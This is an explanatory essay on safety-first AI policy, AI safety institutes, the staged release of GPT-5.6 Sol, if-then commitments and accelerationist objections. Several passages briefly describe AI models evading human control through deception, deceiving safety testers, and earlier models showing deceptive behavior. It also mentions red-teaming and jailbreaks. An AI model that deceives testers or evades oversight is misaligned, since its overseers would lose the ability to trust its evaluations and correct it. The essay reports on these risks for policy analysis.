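# Safety-First AI Policy and the AI Safety Institutes

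## What a safety-first AI policy is and what it is set against

A safety-first AI policy identifies specific dangers and allows AI systems to be developed or released only if those dangers are kept acceptably low. Governments began to adopt the approach in 2023, when Britain and then the United States founded AI safety institutes, technical bodies that test advanced AI models and advise on their risks. Two other camps dispute it. Accelerationists want companies to build and spread AI as fast as possible because they think the harm from delay outweighs the risks, and some of them call the safety-first approach "safetyism". Supporters of steering want governments to influence which uses of AI people develop and adopt, not only how fast AI advances.

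### The release of GPT-5.6 Sol

On June 26, 2026, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced its strongest model so far, GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not release it to the general public. OpenAI explained in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the US government had asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners. Officials worried about the newest models' hacking abilities and wanted to keep criminals and hostile states from using them, as Roytburg and Nolan reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026).

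The Commerce Department then had to decide whether to allow a wider release. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (the former US AI Safety Institute, which has since changed its name again) ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) reports that about 20 partners had access in the meantime and that the government had approved each of them by name. OpenAI described a looser process in which it shared names and officials gave feedback. The department had cleared a wide release by July 8. Quartz (2026) reported that the public rollout began on July 9, thirteen days after the announcement.

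A safety-first official in that department would first ask what damage someone could do with Sol that they could not do without it, and whether the safeguards would stop them.

An accelerationist would ask what harm the wait does. OpenAI itself complained that such a process "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders". The effect on defenders is the awkward part for a safety-first official, because a security team without access to Sol for thirteen days may leave open a flaw it would otherwise have fixed, and no test of the model would measure that loss.

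A supporter of steering would ask what people will use Sol for and who gets to decide. Sol writes code well enough to help a junior programmer take on harder work or to let an employer do without one, and clearance from the Commerce Department covers both uses.

Accelerationists believe the greatest threat to human flourishing is that excessive caution and overregulation will slow or halt AI, according to *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* by Olle Häggström (2024), a Swedish mathematician who writes on AI risk. They place their hopes in growth. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in a 2023 manifesto that "everything good is downstream of growth", a line quoted in *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025), which compares AI manifestos.

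The economist Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize, advocates steering. In *The AI Safety Debate is All Wrong*, Acemoglu (2024) argued that debates about AI safety focus on the wrong issues, and that people should ask who has power and control over the technology. He wants developers to redirect AI towards uses that complement human workers. Fortune (2026) quoted him in August as calling this his "bugbear for almost two decades".

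These stances answer different questions, so one government can hold more than one of them. An official could want a hard test of AI models' hacking skills, quick release of the models that pass, and public money for tools that help nurses. Governments also change stances. On its first day in office, the administration that later held Sol back rescinded a requirement that AI companies submit safety tests to the government.

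### Conditions and bans

People who want to stop AI, or the most advanced kinds of it, often get the same label as supporters of a safety-first policy. The two positions differ on whether a developer can do anything to win approval. Under a safety-first rule, a company that is refused approval can strengthen its safeguards or remove a dangerous ability and then apply again.

Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), a guide to the factions, lists the demands that Senator Bernie Sanders made in September 2026: an immediate pause on AI development until scientists have established clear safety rules, a permanent ban on "superintelligence" (AI more intelligent than humans in all domains), and a treaty with China. Because the pause depends on those rules existing, no company could end it by improving its own model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research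 group that expects misaligned superintelligence to wipe out humanity, takes a roughly similar position. According to Oldenburg and Papyshev, the institute wants an international response that would either halt AI development or regulate it strictly.

Much of the disagreement between these positions is about how far tests and repairs can be trusted. Anyone who thinks that testers can tell a dangerous model from a tolerable one, and that companies can fix what the testers find, has good reason to prefer conditions. Häggström was less confident, writing in 2024 that nobody had presented a convincing plan for giving superintelligent AI goals that match human ones, and that a growing part of the field thought it might also have to slow progress in capabilities. Someone who loses confidence in the tests can therefore move from supporting conditions to supporting a ban without changing their values.

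### What makes a risk clearly defined

A condition on release must address a danger that someone can check for. A risk is clear enough to check for if it has four features, all of which appear in the Sol case.

- Someone or something causes the harm. Here it is a criminal group or a hostile state that uses the model to attack computers. In other scenarios it is the model itself, acting against its operators' wishes.
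- There is a route to the harm. An attacker finds several flaws in a web browser, links them into a "full-chain exploit" that gets through all of the browser's defenses, and uses it on people's machines.
- Testers can measure an ability on which the route depends. OpenAI tested Sol on Chromium (the open-source basis of Google's Chrome) and Firefox. Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an exploit, but did not produce a working full chain on its own.
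- A stated level of that ability triggers action. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own policy on dangerous capabilities, has a "Cyber Critical" threshold, and OpenAI judged that Sol had not crossed it.

With all four in place, people who disagree about AI in general can still agree on whether a given model has crossed the line.

They can also both be wrong. OpenAI conceded that thresholds cannot capture every way in which people may use a model or combine it with other tools, and cited that uncertainty as a reason for releasing Sol in phases even though the model had stayed below the threshold. OpenAI also set the threshold, ran the test and announced the result itself. The US government wants its own measure. An executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026 told the national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities, as Reddy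 explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. An analysis in Just Security, an online law journal, called such a benchmark a sound basis for reviewing models but regretted that the administration would not make the review binding. Because the benchmark is classified, outsiders also cannot judge whether officials have set the level sensibly.

A government can hold back a model as dangerous without meeting this standard. Earlier in June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic cut off foreign access to two of its top models, and Anthropic took them offline. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* condemned the decision as arbitrary. Amazon's report of a jailbreak (a trick for getting past a model's safeguards) had apparently prompted the decision, with no formal testing and no agreed threshold. If that account is right, officials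 had an attacker and a route in mind but no measured ability or trigger level, and Anthropic would have had no way of knowing what would satisfy them.

### Effects without a single test

Job loss does not fit this scheme. The harm comes from thousands of employers, each deciding after release what to do with the model, and the same model can remove work in one firm and add it in another. Acemoglu and his co-author Pascual Restrepo based their account of automation on both effects, with machines displacing labor and also creating new tasks for it. A tester can measure before release how well a model writes code, but nobody can tell from the score how many programmers will lose their jobs, so there is no obvious score at which an official should block its release.

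Dependence is hard to test for in a different way. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) lists it among the known harms of AI as one of the "autonomy harms", which arise when users come to rely too much on a model. Any single answer from a chatbot may be harmless, but dependence builds up over months and varies from user to user. People presumably also rely more on a more helpful model.

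For some diffuse effects, it is not even clear which changes would be improvements. "Gradual disempowerment" is the idea that people could lose their influence over society by small steps, without any single catastrophe. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) gives the example of training models not to flatter users or trap them in private bubbles of belief. This might reduce the danger, but it also gives AI systems and their developers more power to override what users believe, which someone worried about disempowerment could object to.

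Diffuse effects may still turn out to be larger than clearly defined risks. Governments can track them with surveys and employment statistics once a model is in use, but before then they have no result that could justify holding the model back. This gap underlies the criticism that safety policy leaves nobody choosing what AI is for.

### Evaluations, frontier models and institutes

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Harding and Kirk-Giannini give the examples of checking whether a language model can produce hate speech or instructions for making dangerous chemicals. In red-teaming, a common form of evaluation, testers act as ill-intentioned users. OpenAI ran automated red-teaming on Sol's safeguards for more than 700,000 hours of processor time, looking for jailbreaks that would work across many requests.

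Governments mostly reserve this effort for frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Another writer in Just Security criticizes the term as "a bit of tech jargon with its own sketchy origin story".

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that runs such evaluations on advanced models and advises officials on the risks. The term still covers bodies that have dropped "safety" from their names, including Britain's, which was renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. An institute need not have the power to block a release. In the Sol case, the US center did the testing and the Commerce Department gave the clearance.

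### Where the word "safetyism" comes from

The critics' word, "safetyism", began on American university campuses. Pamela Paresky coined it, and the lawyer Greg Lukianoff and the psychologist Jonathan Haidt made it widely known in their 2018 book *The Coddling of the American Mind*, which argued that overprotection harms students. In *The Safety Police*, Haidt and Lukianoff define safetyism as a culture in which safety has become "a sacred value", so that people will not trade it off against other practical and moral concerns, however unlikely or trivial the danger. They add that protection can backfire, as when children were kept away from peanuts, which they say turned out to be a main cause of peanut allergies.

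The word "safetyism" reached AI policy by April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, when the finance writer Byrne Hobart and the tech founder Tobias Huber published *Against Safetyism* (Hobart and Huber, 2023) in the newsletter Pirate Wires. Their editor, Mike Solana, suggested in his introduction that safetyism was perhaps more dangerous than any of the field's existential concerns. The essay's opening, reprinted in RealClearBooks' *Against Safetyism* (2023), dismisses the doomsday scenarios as resting on questionable assumptions, for example that nobody can build safety measures into these systems or contain them. In their 2024 book *Boom*, Hobart and Huber make the same argument about AI that was made about peanuts, that a precaution can cause the harm it is meant to prevent. In a passage reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2025), they warn that the obsession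 with aligning AI to human wishes could, by holding up progress, "become an existential risk in itself".

By definition, a sacred value admits no trade-offs, but a trigger level is a trade-off written down in advance. Below that level, officials accept the remaining risk for the sake of the benefits. The charge of treating safety as sacred therefore fits a permanent ban better than it fits the decision on Sol. A critic can reply that officials may set the level so low, or test so slowly, that in practice they make no trade-off. That is a fair worry, but it needs evidence about particular levels and delays, beyond the label "sacred".

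Hardly anyone accepts the label "safetyist". In an exchange on Roots of Progress, a newsletter about technological progress, one writer praised the safety engineering of nuclear power stations but wrote, "I don't consider myself to be on the 'safetyist' side!", and called the choice between safetyism and its opposite a false one. Häggström is a rare exception. He places himself mostly on the AI safety side and writes of "AI safetyists" without scorn. By 2026 the word had become somewhat less pejorative, and Texas Public Radio used "Safetyists" as a neutral heading in its guide, next to "Effective altruists" and "AI ethics".

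### Narrow and broad "AI safety"

"AI safety" is also a disputed term. Some use it only for catastrophic risks, above all the possibility that very capable AI escapes human control, while others use it for every harm that AI does. Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the broad meaning, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This includes bias, surveillance and economic harm as well as terrorism. They argue that policymakers would do better to weigh each harm on its merits than to draw arbitrary lines between them.

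Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of extinction from AI for well over a decade, wants separate names for keeping AI from killing everyone and for making sure banks use AI to make fair loans. Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, agrees for practical reasons. He asks readers to imagine America's workplace safety agency also having to prevent discrimination, retrain laid-off workers and cut carbon emissions. He also fears that political fights over chatbots and diversity would hurt uncontroversial work, such as keeping AI from helping anyone build biological weapons.

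The sociologist Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, answered that AI safety had always been broad and that the newcomers were narrowing it. She contrasted Britain's institute, which had confined itself to technical questions about future advanced systems, with the American approach, which covered teenagers' mental health, consumer fraud and the surveillance of workers. Albergotti found the same breadth in the new US institute, whose mandate included nuclear weapons, privacy and workforce skills.

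From here on, "AI safety" covers only severe harms from the most capable models, whether people misuse a model or lose control of it. This definition is slightly wider than Yudkowsky's and includes most of the risks for which governments have tried to write tests and thresholds.

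## 2023 and 2024: governments pick the risks to guard against

At the start of 2023 governments had no agreed list of the AI dangers that policy should address. Two open letters that spring raised the question. On March 22 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on risks from AI, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The institute reported 27,565 signatures by May 5. The signers included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, and Acemoglu, who complained a year later that the AI safety debate was about the wrong issues.

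The signatories asked whether to let machines flood public debate with propaganda, whether to automate away all jobs, "including the fulfilling ones", and whether to risk losing control of civilization. They wanted labs and outside experts to use the pause to write safety protocols that would make advanced systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not stop. No leading lab announced a pause. A government that tried to impose one would have had trouble deciding when to end it, because nobody had yet written the protocols.

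On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a second letter, a single sentence urging the world to treat the risk of human extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It left out the March letter's concerns about propaganda and jobs and made no specific demand, which made it easy to sign. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it, although the March letter had asked their companies to stop work. Leaders from Meta did not, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

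### A license for the most dangerous models

The first detailed plan came in July, when 24 researchers from AI companies, think tanks and universities proposed rules for models that could threaten public safety. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, gave four examples of dangerous abilities:

- helping a non-expert design and make new biological or chemical weapons
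- producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader
- carrying out cyberattacks that cause catastrophic harm
- evading human control through deception.

They conceded that it was "not clear where the line" between dangerous and tolerable abilities should fall.

Under their plan, experts would write safety standards, companies would report to regulators on the models they were training, and some mechanism would make companies comply. The strictest mechanism they considered was licensing. To get a license to release a model, a developer would have to show that it had met the standards, much as a drug company must test a drug before selling it. Developers might also need a license to develop a model, because thieves can steal it before its release. Similarly, the United States already requires special certificates for experimental aircraft because research on them is itself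 dangerous.

Anderljung and colleagues wanted licenses only for the riskiest models, and only where other rules looked inadequate. They thought that licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the danger. They also warned that regulation can entrench big companies and that regulators without enough expertise can end up serving the industry they oversee.

They wanted test results to determine how a company could release a model, whatever the legal mechanism. They sketched four levels of risk, with an example of each.

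| Assessed risk | Example | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers elementary-school biology questions and some high-school ones | Releases it without extra restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but real uncertainty | An assistant that reads scientific papers as well as a person but has no new ideas | Releases it, watches closely for new evidence and keeps the trained parameters from high-risk parties |
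| Some severe risks, some safe uses | An assistant that helps create vaccines but, without safeguards, could also predict which pathogens would escape them | Checks customers' identities, limits further training by customers and bans some uses |
| Severe risk that safeguards cannot reliably reduce | An assistant that can design new pathogens capable of causing a pandemic like COVID and order their manufacture | Does not release it, guards it against theft and considers deleting it |

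GPT-5.6 Sol would probably belong with the vaccine assistant. Most of the hard decisions fall in the two middle levels, where the developer may release the model and the debate is over the safeguards.

In 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jason Matheny, head of the research organization RAND, both spoke in favor of AI licensing before the US Senate, according to *Certified Safe* (2024). Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a framework that would have made licenses depend on risk management and testing before release, but Congress did not enact it. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 expressly rules out creating a mandatory license (Michigan Public, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026).

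### The executive order and the Bletchley summit

On October 30, 2023, President Biden issued an executive order telling the Commerce Department to make companies disclose their plans for training the most powerful models, the measures protecting those models from theft, and the results of their safety tests. The order did not require companies to get a license or other permission before releasing a model. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) defines these models by three dangers: "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

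Nobody could measure those dangers reliably at the time, so officials used the amount of computation in training as a stand-in. Until the department set something better, the duty to report applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Anderljung and colleagues had suggested 10^26 as an amount that perhaps no model had yet reached. The threshold is easy to enforce because a company can count operations before it finishes training. But the count does not measure what a model can do, and a smaller model with better training data may be more dangerous than a larger one. The next administration rescinded the rule after less than fifteen months.

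Two days after Biden signed the order, Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. They warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" through misuse or failures of control. They were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They committed to cooperate on research and develop policies at home, but the declaration contained no binding rules.

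On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU, without China, went further. They met companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta and backed joint safety testing, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). Britain and the United States were setting up their AI safety institutes to do this work.

### Why these dangers made the list

The list of risks narrowed between July and November 2023. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack and loss of control appeared in the July proposal, in Biden's October order and, in broader terms, at Bletchley. Disinformation was one of the four examples in July, but it was missing from the order's definition, and the governments at Bletchley mentioned it only as a risk that AI might amplify. Three considerations explain most of this narrowing, although no government set them out as formal criteria.

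The harm is severe and hard to undo. Anderljung and colleagues had in mind significant physical harm or the disruption of key functions of society on a global scale. Nobody can recall a virus that has begun to spread, or a model whose weights (the trained parameters) others have copied. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them on several websites.

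The harm also falls on third parties. Someone who dislikes a chatbot's bad advice can stop using it, but the victims of a biological attack may never have used the model at all. The developer can't rely on customer complaints either, since an attacker who got the help they wanted has no reason to complain. Anderljung and colleagues added that criminals and hostile governments are much harder to regulate than companies in safety-critical industries, which is a reason to act on the model before such people can get it.

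Evaluators can test for some risks by checking whether novices with a model get further on a laboratory task than novices with only a search engine, or whether the model can break into a practice computer network. Disinformation is harder to test for in this way, because the ability to write persuasive text is useful both to a company drafting internal messages and to a propagandist, and the developer cannot tell in advance who will use it.

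The three dangers fit these considerations unevenly. Finding flaws in software also helps defenders, who may gain more than attackers if they repair the flaws quickly enough. Loss of control is the hardest to test for. Anderljung and colleagues expected it to be harder to test whether a model reliably does what people intend than to test for dangerous abilities, partly because a sufficiently capable model might deceive the testers. Governments seem to have kept loss of control on the list despite the poor tests because of how bad it would be.

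### If-then commitments

Governments listed the dangers, but companies wrote most of the rules for what to do when they finish a new model, in the form of "if-then commitments". Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). His main example concerns weapons and has five steps.

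1. Name the threat. A model could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, so that many more people could make one.
2. Set a capability threshold, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire. The model can coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon.
3. Test how close the model is to that ability.
4. Apply the matching safeguards. The developer may offer the model only where a determined attacker would reliably fail to get the advice, and must store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it.
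5. Stop if the safeguards are missing. A developer that cannot provide them should not release the model or even keep it, and should probably pause further development once there are signs that a model is nearing the threshold.

Testing is the difficult step because nobody can run the ideal experiment, which would give determined novices basic equipment and the model, ask them to make a weapon, and compare their success with that of a group without the model. Researchers can instead set laboratory tasks that use a harmless pathogen, or have a human expert play the part of a future model over a chat service to find out where advice helps most. Both take time, and in 2024 most testers only asked the model questions about chemistry and biology.

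A question test is much better at ruling danger out than at establishing it. A model that scores worse than people working without AI is unlikely to give good advice on weapons, but a model that scores well may still be useless to someone whose laboratory culture has failed. Testers may also miss an ability that a better prompt would bring out, or credit the model with skill when it has only memorized similar questions. To avoid missing abilities, Karnofsky proposes giving experienced researchers the time and resources to get the best performance they can out of the model. Because the tests are generally easier than making a real weapon, he also suggests leaving a buffer, so that safeguards start when a model seems to be approaching the threshold.

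Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels and named the safeguards for each one. According to the Carnegie paper, a model reached level 3 if it could "substantially increase the risk of deliberately-caused catastrophic harm", for example by spreading dangerous abilities or making attacks cheaper. Anthropic began with tests for bioweapons. Level 3 required the company to protect the model's weights well enough that criminals and terrorists would probably fail to steal them and hostile states could succeed only at significant expense. It also required strong measures against misuse, including a maximum time for responding to jailbreaks. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to the original wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining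 safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted similar frameworks, but the fourth step differed. OpenAI rated models from "low" to "critical" in four categories of risk and scored them with their safeguards in place, so a company team could repair a failing model and test it again. Under its framework, "only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed". Google DeepMind named its thresholds, but its 2024 version left safeguards to be chosen case by case, so an outsider could not tell in advance what would happen if a model crossed one.

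In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments turned these policies into an international pledge at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed, including Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to define the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. The companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Under the full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company sets its own thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate". The text contains no penalties. Bengio welcomed the promise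 to halt dangerous models but said that regulation would have to accompany it. Governments also agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, including AI that helps with biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

The promise to stop was the weakest part. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in one-sided commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky supported the change and now thinks the earlier strategy of specific commitments was a mistake. The duty to publish has lasted better, and California, New York and the European Union have begun to require frontier developers to publish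 their frameworks for managing catastrophic risk.

### Acting before anyone is hurt

Governments often regulate a product after it has injured people. Supporters of the safety-first approach think this would be too late for frontier AI, and Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons. First, dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, sometimes after release. Users found, for example, that telling a model to reason step by step made it much better at solving problems. Second, safeguards can fail, because people keep inventing new jailbreaks. Third, models spread quickly through theft, copying or publication. If governments wait for a first attack, the model used in it may already be on thousands of computers. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, drew a comparison with pandemics, which "were not on the public's radar before COVID-19".

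An if-then rule is supposed to make early action less of a burden. If people expect the danger soon, they can expect the safeguards to take effect soon too. People who never expect it lose little beyond the cost of running the tests, since they think no model will cross the threshold. Transformer pointed out that a group of prominent researchers who wanted evidence-based AI policy had arrived at much the same design, which matches possible conditions to policy responses.

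The bargain depends on thresholds that both sides can trust, and in 2023 and 2024 people wrote thresholds for abilities that no model had. Karnofsky noted that experiments with human experts might provide evidence on whether the basic account of the weapons risk was legitimate, so companies had adopted the tripwire before anyone had fully tested that account.

Anthropic's experience since then bears out the worry. After two and a half years, Anthropic (2026) described its preset capability levels as "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question. The results were also ambiguous, and by the time such trials ended, more powerful models were available.

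Some people on the safety side have the opposite complaint. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes commitments that someone might have written in 2020, such as pausing if an AI showed what looked like deceptive behavior. Models have since shown such behavior, and companies did not pause. A threshold constrains nobody if people revise it whenever a model gets near it.

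A doubtful threshold does much less damage when it triggers an inexpensive safeguard than when it halts a model. When Anthropic could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the stricter protections anyway, and it reports that level 3, which it activated in May 2025, was feasible at reasonable cost. A company or government that stops a model must justify a very large loss, and an ambiguous laboratory trial will rarely persuade the people who bear that loss. The evidence so far therefore supports using early thresholds to trigger more testing and stronger safeguards much more than it supports using them to justify a ban.

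### The harms that were already happening

Other critics thought governments were guarding against the wrong risks. As soon as the pause letter appeared, researchers who study discrimination and other social harms objected that it drew attention to speculative risks and away from damage the industry was already doing (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024, *Views on AI aren't binary*).

The Bletchley summit intensified the dispute. AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions, had documented harmful ones about welfare payments, credit scores and police reports. In *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks*, AlgorithmWatch's response to the summit, Marsh argued that the people affected had little power to challenge such decisions. He thought the focus on frontier risks gave more attention to technology companies and well-funded organizations that already had plenty. The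 blog Crooked Timber said the summit ignored harms such as refugees losing asylum claims because of mistranslated testimony.

Deepak P (2024), in *AI Safety*, argued that the new safety tests could make these harms worse. Suppose an AI system rejects a job applicant for reasons connected with her race or gender. She cannot see the reasons, so she has no basis for a complaint, and tests for bioweapons or hacking will not uncover those reasons. The employer can still describe the system as safe. Deepak P feared that racist predictive policing and discriminatory insurance pricing could come to seem respectable in the same way.

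Safety advocates replied that governments can address both present harms and catastrophic risks. The Center for AI Safety wrote that it was crucial to address the harms people were already suffering, and Anderljung and colleagues described their rules as one part of a broader set of policies. Biden's order is the best evidence that governments can do both. It defined the three catastrophic dangers and also opposed discrimination in hiring, housing and healthcare, "undue worker surveillance" and the misuse of personal data. The Bletchley declaration is weaker evidence. Its signatories affirmed the importance of human rights, fairness, privacy and reducing bias, but the agenda they set for themselves covered only frontier risks.

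The two kinds of harm may also call for different responses. Marsh wrote that the existing harms "don't demand innovation" but need closer adherence to existing human rights. Discrimination in hiring was already illegal in many countries, and enforcing those laws takes investigators and access to employers' records. But no regulator had a routine for checking whether a new model could help someone build a weapon, so governments had to invent one. This is a reasonable argument for a specialized safety institute, as long as someone also funds the investigators.

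At least one frontier risk that critics called science fiction has since become a practical concern. Crooked Timber described the summit as looking hundreds of years ahead, but less than three years later US officials were holding back Sol because of what hackers might do with it. Nobody has comparable evidence for extinction risk. By 2025 AlgorithmWatch said that it took long-term risks seriously too, and its objection had shifted to how people weigh them. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) criticized multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by all future generations, because the result outweighs any wrong done to people alive today. That is a serious objection to arguments that rest on the distant future, but not to testing models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, whose victims would include people alive now.

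## From 2023 on: the accelerationist case and the positions in between

AlgorithmWatch and the other critics of the Bletchley summit wanted governments to guard against different harms. Accelerationists objected to how governments compared harms. In their view, officials weighed the dangers of a new model against a present they treated as safe, although people die every day of illnesses that AI might help to cure.

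Accelerationists make four arguments: that delay harms people, that people learn to make a technology safe by using it, that if one country holds back a technology, a rival will build it, and that safety rules hand power to a few firms and the state. Someone can accept one of these and reject the others.

### What accelerationists wrote

The passage of Hobart and Huber's "Against Safetyism" that RealClearBooks reprinted begins with two doomsday thought experiments. The "paperclip maximizer" is an AI that uses up the world's resources because someone told it to make paperclips. "Roko's basilisk" is an imagined future AI that punishes people who did not help to create it. Hobart and Huber think these stories wrongly give machines the traits of living things, for example by assuming that a superintelligent AI will "invariably turn evil". Their editor, Solana, was more cautious. He called himself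 "not a blind accelerationist" and thought concern about AI generally justified, but he had no patience for talk of firebombing data centers.

Hobart and Huber's *Boom* (2024) attributes economic stagnation in general to risk aversion. It proposes financial bubbles as a remedy because they put more money into experiments than careful investors would and gather determined people around a mission. Ben Thompson explains in Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles* that the book distinguishes useful "inflection bubbles" from damaging ones such as the subprime mortgage bubble. As his own example of a useful bust, Thompson cites the companies that went bankrupt after laying the fiber-optic cable that carries today's internet.

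Reviewers were less sure that bubbles are good. Bayesian Investor's *Boom* (2024) found the claim "somewhat true", partly because Hobart and Huber redefine "bubble". According to The New Atlantis' *Are We Under-Bubbled?*, their bubbles need a closed belief system whose members stop trying to persuade outsiders. That might help a group pursue an unpopular insight, but it is bad for a group that may need to hear from outsiders that its AI model is dangerous.

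Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in technology companies, published *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) a week after the one-sentence letter on extinction and *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) two weeks before Biden's executive order. In the manifesto he argues that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited, so he concludes that technology is the only lasting source. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the creators of a technology keep about 2% of the value it produces. If that holds for AI, users lose far more than the maker when a government blocks a model.

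Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that bases its ideas on thermodynamics. Two early members, who write as Beff Jezos and bayeslord, set out those ideas in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* in July 2022, four months before the release of ChatGPT. They say that matter tends to arrange itself to capture more energy, and that life, intelligence and capitalism are successive results of that tendency. They want people to follow this "will of the universe" and speed it up.

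One objection is that a tendency in nature gives nobody a reason to help it along. A reader replied to the post with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a cancer patient because the nutrients in her body could feed younger living things. But the movement's argument about markets does not depend on the physics. In this view, regulators have only crude models of a complex economy and too little information to steer it, so many competing experiments will find good uses for AI faster than a central plan will.

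### Delay has victims

Andreessen argues that slowing AI will lead to deaths it could have prevented, which he calls "a form of murder". A more careful version of the argument compares AI regulation with drug regulation. A drug regulator can err by approving a harmful drug or by holding back a good one. People harmed by an approved drug can be identified and can sue, but when patients die waiting for a good drug, they die of the disease they already had, and their families never learn that a treatment was awaiting approval. Officials who hear only from people harmed by approved drugs will tend to approve new ones too slowly.

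The delays can be long. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, a law article that mostly attacks the race argument, Abiri (2025) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 months after a series of reforms that began in 1992. For a drug that saves 1,000 lives a year, the shorter review would save about 1,400 more lives.

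Accelerationists add that precaution favors whatever already exists. *The Coward's Epistemology* (Capitalism Magazine, 2026) points out that coal plants killed more people every year than nuclear power has in its entire history, yet regulators obstructed nuclear power for decades without applying the same precaution to coal. *The Enemies of Progress* (From the New World) argues that hundreds of thousands more people would probably have died without Operation Warp Speed, the US program that accelerated COVID vaccines.

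The FDA's record also supports the reply that slow review is a much stronger reason to speed up review than to abolish it. Abiri credits the shorter reviews to more resources, fixed deadlines and clear rules about evidence, and the agency still requires evidence that a drug is safe.

The longer a safety test delays a model's release, the more it must reduce risk to justify the delay. Suppose the model would save *b* lives a day, the test takes *t* days, and the test lowers the chance of a disaster that would kill *H* people by *p*. On a simple count of lives, the delay is justified if *p* × *H* is greater than *b* × *t*. As an invented example, suppose the model would save 100 lives a day and the disaster would kill a million people. In a delay of thirteen days, like the one for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model would have saved 1,300 lives, so the test must lower the chance of disaster by more than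 0.13 percentage points. In a six-month pause of the kind the March 2023 letter requested, it would have saved about 18,000 lives, so the reduction must be about fourteen times as large.

Nobody knows the real numbers to put into the formula. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of catastrophic risk from AI have no past cases or precise models behind them, and that nobody can reliably count the benefits that restrictions prevent. The formula therefore cannot show that Sol's delay was right, but it does show that the accelerationist needs much weaker assumptions to make the case against a pause than against a short test.

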